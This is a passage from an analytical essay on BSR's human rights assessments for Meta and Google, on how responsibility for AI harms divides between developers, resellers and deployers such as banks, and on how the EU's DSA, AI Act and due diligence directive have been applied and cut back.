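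Some of Meta's changes address the causes BSR identified. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched a system that detects Arabic dialects and sends posts to the reviewers most likely to understand them. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its update contains no measurements.

Meta dropped a recommendation to tell users more precisely why they had received a strike, and another to track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. It cited other priorities and limited resources. It did not say the recommendations had gone out of date, which Allison-Hope says can happen. Meta was still working on disclosing how often governments, including Israel's, ask it to remove content that is legal but may break its rules. These measures would help outsiders check Meta's conduct, but BSR could not require Meta to adopt them.

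### Allison-Hope's replies to the critics

Meta commissioned both assessments and supplied much of the evidence. Facebook chose to publish the Myanmar report and could comment on it before BSR finished it. BSR cautions in both reports that its conclusions are valid only if the information it received was accurate and complete. Allison-Hope replies that he has "confidence in the robustness of every assessment", but outsiders cannot test this. The 2022 report on Israel and Palestine is better evidence of independence, because in it BSR told Meta, its client, that the company's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinians' rights to free expression and non-discrimination. Meta may have influenced the choice of questions more than the findings. It commissioned a rapid exercise on a single month in 2021, and the Myanmar assessment did not examine the effects of ranking.

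He has a fuller answer to the complaint that BSR neglected the past in Myanmar. He says assessments often look forward and recommend action, while audits often look back, investigate specific cases and search for root causes. By that definition, the critics were asking for an audit. But the Israel and Palestine exercise, which he lists among his human rights assessments, also dealt with past events, examined individual removals and proposed root causes. Its findings were much more specific than those from Myanmar, where a similar exercise could have tested whether Facebook contributed to the violence.

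Allison-Hope also argues that the people a company affects directly often have different priorities from experts abroad, who are quicker to call for it to leave. The Myanmar interviews offer some support for this, as one interviewee told BSR that "we are not in the delete-Facebook camp". But whether Facebook should stay is a separate question from what it owed the Rohingya. Most of those who fled had gone to Bangladesh, and the report describes no visit there. BSR kept its interviewees' identities confidential, so some may have been Rohingya, but it was largely unable to reach the people who had suffered most.

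Allison-Hope says some of his highest-impact work has also been among his most criticised. He says it fell short of the ideal but set new activities in motion. He doesn't name the projects, though the Myanmar assessment and the Israel and Palestine assessment would both fit. Their impact is plausible but hard to measure, because BSR noted in each case that the company had already started on some of what it recommended. Even if the assessments improved later policy, that would not settle whether earlier victims should have received remedy.

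His most important reply is that assessments go out of date quickly, so companies should invest in continuing due diligence. That means reviewing risk registers every year, keeping in regular contact with affected people, and training staff outside the human rights team. Later events in both places support him. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, little more than two years after BSR's report. In February 2024, during a far larger war in Gaza, Meta answered questions about its due diligence partly by supplying BSR's study of the May 2021 fighting and its own progress update, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta response on heightened human rights due diligence in OPT/Israel* (2024).

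Continuing due diligence would also answer much of the criticism about timing, since a yearly review could have brought the 2012 warnings to senior managers long before 2017. Ruggie points out that the UNGPs already call for companies to carry out due diligence before they enter a market and to repeat it as conditions change. Telenor did carry out due diligence before it entered Myanmar.

The drawback is that a company's own staff would do most of this work out of public view, whereas the two BSR reports gave critics something to quote. Allison-Hope proposes that companies address this by publishing their registers of risks to people, in the format US companies use to tell investors about risks to the business. That would make it much harder for a company to say it had not seen a danger coming, but it would not require the company to disclose what had already happened or compensate anyone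 for it.

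## Responsibility beyond AI developers, and what the law should require

Google and Meta built the products that BSR assessed for them, but most companies that use AI buy it from somebody else. Allison-Hope has long argued that human rights specialists give these buyers far too little attention.

In *Beyond the technology industry*, the second paper of the Blueprint, Allison-Hope and Hodge (2018) argued that every industry would be implicated in the harms AI does to society. AI in health care, for example, could improve treatment but put patients' privacy and informed consent at risk. They advised companies outside the technology industry to map the human rights risks of the AI they use, buy it responsibly, and join industry-wide assessments.

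BSR returned to the subject in 2019, after a year of applying the Blueprint with its member companies. It had kept giving technology companies similar advice, such as refusing to sell to buyers likely to misuse a product and setting rules for its use. Much of this advice depends on changing what somebody else does, with "no guarantee of success". BSR therefore asked why it spent most of its time with companies that contribute to harm or are linked to it, and much less with those that might cause it. Its examples of companies that might cause harm were shops that use AI to catch thieves, airlines that check passengers' faces at boarding, and car makers that collect location data and share it with governments.

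In 2024 Allison-Hope said that, given 100 units of effort to improve the effects of technology sold to businesses and governments, he would devote about 50 to developers and 50 to deployers. His impression, which was not based on measurement, was that the field's actual split was nearer 90 to 10 in favour of developers. He seems to have hesitated over how much influence to attribute to deployers, since his heading gives them "as much influence" as developers, but he cites the same heading in a footnote as "more influence". He often wondered whether he was "engaging with the wrong company entirely".

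### Who can see the harm, and who can fix it

Suppose a bank buys a program that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. A software developer built the program, and a reseller installed it and connected it to the bank's records. The program treats disability benefits as unstable income, so it recommends rejecting many applicants who live on those benefits.

| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
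|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and test results, but usually not the bank's applications | The program itself, and who may buy it |
| Reseller | The program's settings and the bank's systems, perhaps at several banks | Which data the program receives, and how it is set up |
| Bank | Applications, decisions and complaints | The cut-off score, whether staff can overrule the program, and whether to use it at all |

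The developer often can't see more because privacy controls rightly keep it out of its customers' data. The bank could find the problem by comparing rejection rates and stop the harm the same day by having staff decide these cases, but it can't retrain the program. The reseller might be the first to notice the same pattern at three banks. Allison-Hope thinks resellers and other intermediaries are unusually well placed to understand both ends of the chain, and says hardly anyone studies them.

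His former colleagues examined the chain in more detail in BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). Allison-Hope is not one of the four authors, but they thank him for his input. They divide the chain into data suppliers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on), developers who build products on those models, deployers, and individual users.

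The BSR authors agree with him that deployers are best placed to notice risks in their own use of a system. They also argue that foundation model makers can't remove every risk at the source, because they don't know what customers will build and because what is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. A model that refused to discuss disability might prevent some discrimination, but it would be useless to a charity that advises people on benefits.

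However, BSR adds that many deployers lack the money or technical skill to fix what they find. If the fault in the loan program lies in an underlying foundation model, the bank's complaint has to go through the reseller and the developer before it reaches the company that can fix the fault. More attention to deployers would therefore help a lot with finding harm, but less with repairing it.

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, also supports his diagnosis. It focuses on governments and businesses that use AI without developing it. The group, which promotes the UNGPs, drew on more than 75 written submissions and concluded that many businesses' understanding of what deploying AI means for human rights "remains in its early stages". That was almost seven years after the Blueprint, so the gap he pointed to was real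 and lasting, whatever the exact ratio. The Working Group also states that a company's responsibility covers AI systems that others developed, so the bank can't excuse itself by saying that it only bought the program.

### Small companies and whole systems

Allison-Hope also worries that the field pays too little attention to "little tech". He argues that public scrutiny has pushed the largest companies to build fairly sophisticated safeguards, while smaller ones can do serious harm unnoticed. His examples include spyware and workplace software that tracks productivity or monitors messages. Unlike small companies in most other industries, small technology companies can quickly gain customers all over the world.

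The UNGPs apply to companies of every size. Under the official commentary on Principle 14, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 14* reproduces, small companies may have simpler procedures, but their measures must match the severity of their effects on human rights. Getting small companies to comply is difficult. Allison-Hope's best example is NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker that was restrained by public exposure and government action rather than by its own due diligence. Outside researchers exposed what its product did, most investors then avoided it, and the Biden administration barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that foreign governments could use to violate human rights.

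He also wants assessments that cover a whole system of companies. During a coup, a telecommunications company may have hundreds of staff in the country but little idea of what people are posting, whereas a social media company can see the posts but may have nobody there. A step that suits one company could also do damage if the other took it. For example, a social media company can remove a single post, but a telecommunications company might have to block the entire site to suppress it.

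Almost all of his own assessments were for single companies. The exceptions include work for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online. Joint assessments would probably help most where companies already want to cooperate; a spyware seller, for example, has no reason to join one. A recommendation addressed to an entire industry may also leave no one responsible for acting on it.

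### Can developers use this to shift the blame?

A developer could misuse the argument about deployers to avoid responsibility. If asked about the rejected loan applicants, it could say the bank chose the cut-off score, while the bank could say it merely followed the program.

Allison-Hope anticipated this, writing that technology companies bear a lot of responsibility for the harm their products do and adding "don't quote me as saying otherwise!" His 100 units measure the effort of human rights specialists, not shares of blame. Under the UNGPs, one company's responsibility doesn't shrink because another company is also responsible, so in the hiring example the bank and the developer can both owe remedy.

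That answers the objection in principle. In practice, an emphasis on deployers' choices helps a developer argue that it is merely linked to the harm and owes nothing. BSR's Myanmar assessment applied much the same reasoning to Facebook, with users in the place of the bank. BSR's 2025 assessment usefully proposes that when several companies must act together to remedy a harm, a single point of contact should coordinate them to prevent "finger-pointing". The companies could still argue about who pays. For a loan applicant, the natural contact would be the bank, since the applicant may never have heard of the other companies.

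An even split also suits some products better than others. A few companies make the models behind thousands of products, so one correction by a model developer may protect people whom work with individual banks would not reach. Some harms, such as the Hugging Face break-in, involve no deployer.

### What he likes and dislikes about the new laws

A bank or supermarket chain faces less public pressure over AI than Google does, so changing its behaviour will probably require legislation. Allison-Hope argues that technology regulation must cover how companies deploy the technology. He has welcomed three EU laws that could help.

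- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits.
- The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and places duties on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring staff or judging whether someone can repay a loan.
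- The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment.

He took part in the first DSA risk assessments in 2022 and 2023, though he doesn't name the companies. In March 2024, when the directive was still a proposal, he dismissed talk of "mere compliance". He favours ticking boxes if it means a company has completed a human rights assessment and consulted the people affected. He wants companies to follow the spirit of these laws as well as the letter, so that a duty to consult leads to real conversations.

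Allison-Hope's most technical complaint concerns Recital 79, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, which suggests how platforms might judge the significance of a risk. He believes it is meant to describe the UNGPs' severity test and "gets it wrong". He doesn't explain the error, but it is easy to see by comparing the recital's official wording (Council of the European Union, 2022) with the UNGPs' "scale, scope and irremediable character".

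| UNGPs | DSA Recital 79 |
|---|---|
| Scale (how grave the harm is) | No equivalent |
| Scope (how many people suffer it) | Whether it "can affect a large number of persons" |
| Irremediable character (how hard it is to put right) | "its potential irreversibility, or how difficult it is to remedy" |

The recital leaves out gravity and covers irremediability twice. Suppose an online mob finds a journalist's address and beats her so badly that she spends a month in hospital before recovering fully. The harm could look minor on the recital's criteria because it affects one person and heals, even though it is clearly grave. However, the recital introduces these criteria as examples and separately directs platforms to consider "severity". A platform that knows the UNGPs can therefore apply the full test, but one that relies on the recital alone may not.

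Allison-Hope also objects that the DSA treats fundamental rights as a separate category of risk from civic discourse and public health, since voting and health are also matters of human rights.

He also criticizes a common way that laws try to change companies. He calls it a "paper chase" because companies pass contractual demands up and down the value chain. The bank makes the reseller promise that the loan program respects human rights, the reseller gets the same promise from the developer, and everyone has a signed document, but nobody has tested the program. He says conflict minerals regulation took this approach and came nowhere near the core of the problem. Contracts can still be useful when they restrict something specific and somebody checks that they are followed, and BSR itself told Google to limit the use of Celebrity Recognition through its terms of service.

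He also believes that long, complex rules defeat accountability because they keep lawyers and consultants busy, produce equally long reports, and bury the main problems in detail. He thinks audits should come last, to confirm that a company has met a standard. He has been in meetings where the instruction was to "achieve a C-minus" and in others where people wanted to do the best job possible, and he says both kinds of company can pass an audit.

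### Three rounds of DSA assessments

Platforms have published enough reports under the DSA to test his optimism. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group in The Hague, reviewed those that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube published between 2023 and 2025. According to its *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), the reports in their current form are unlikely to give outsiders meaningful insight into how platforms reduce risks.

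Each report runs to more than 100 pages. ECNL found that the later ones had a clearer structure, and most now have a section on fundamental rights, but the content had not meaningfully improved. None covered the full range of rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. TikTok gave a single rating of "medium" to its remaining risk to all fundamental rights and did not explain how it had judged severity or likelihood. These findings support Allison-Hope's worry about treating human rights as one category among several, and count against his hope that the DSA's focus on the Charter would lead to effective assessments.

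Some of the most telling figures are in the platforms' other publications. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the content in the complaints it received, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. People mostly complain when they think they have a good case, so these figures don't mean that half of all removals are wrong. But a serious risk assessment would have discussed them, and ECNL found no real discussion in either company's report. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, a gap similar to the one Arabic and Hebrew speakers faced in 2021.

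ECNL judged the reports against recommendations it had helped write, and it could see only what the platforms published, so the companies may have done better work internally. Still, after three rounds, there is little public evidence that specialists inside the companies have upheld the spirit of the law, as Allison-Hope hoped they would.

The review also complicates his case for simplicity. ECNL wants the European Commission to tell platforms clearly what data to disclose and what standards to meet, which means more rules. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the values that platforms must protect under the DSA as vaguely defined and contestable. Broad language lets companies decide what counts as a medium risk and gives auditors little basis for disagreeing. The solution may be short but exact rules, such as a requirement to publish the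 share of appeals that succeed in each language. Allison-Hope's proposal that all companies report on risks to people in one fixed format is such a rule.

He also worried that complying with EU law would draw attention away from the countries where the needs are greatest. The DSA deals with risks inside the EU, so it would not have required Facebook to assess its effects in Myanmar. In February 2026 the DSA Human Rights Alliance published principles asking regulators to consider the law's effects across borders, according to EDRi's *Ensuring human rights-based, global perspectives in the DSA enforcement* (2026). The UN Working Group points to a similar gap in the AI Act, which lets companies export systems that they are not allowed to use in the EU.

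### The AI Act and the due diligence directive after the cuts

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to do so. Independent experts delivered the first draft of the code in November 2024 and planned to finish by April 2025, according to ISD's *Newsletter Policy Digest No17* (2025). Rights groups protested when the third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination, to a list that companies could choose to consider. The final code, from July 2025, requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they largely decide for themselves whether a risk to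 those rights counts as systemic.

The drafters could point out that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas quite simple software can discriminate. Much discrimination also arises in deployment, as Allison-Hope has said for years. But if developers may leave the problem largely to deployers, the rules for deployers matter more, and the EU has postponed them.

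Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for high-risk systems, which had been due that August, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The bank in the loan example therefore has 16 more months before it must follow these rules, including the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that real banks were pleased with the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot.

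The amendments did add some protection, including a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that make nude images of real people without consent. Critics who think the Act asks too much are not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Allison-Hope's complaint about complexity supports a similar conclusion, since a company confused by the high-risk rules in 2026 may be just as confused in 2027.

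The EU cut the due diligence directive more deeply. As adopted in 2024, it covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the due diligence provisions into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the package a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark for corporate accountability.

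One aim of the package was to limit the demands that large companies pass on to smaller ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site. That partly meets Allison-Hope's objection to the paper chase. But the directive was already a poor fit for AI, because it mainly covers a company's own operations and suppliers and largely ignores what customers do with a product. In 2024 he was "somewhat optimistic" that new laws would spread the UNGPs to the many companies that nobody assesses. The directive now applies mostly to very large companies, many of which attract scrutiny anyway, and a company the size of NSO Group falls far below the threshold. The AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to what he asked for, because they also cover deployers and small developers, but companies don't have to follow them yet.
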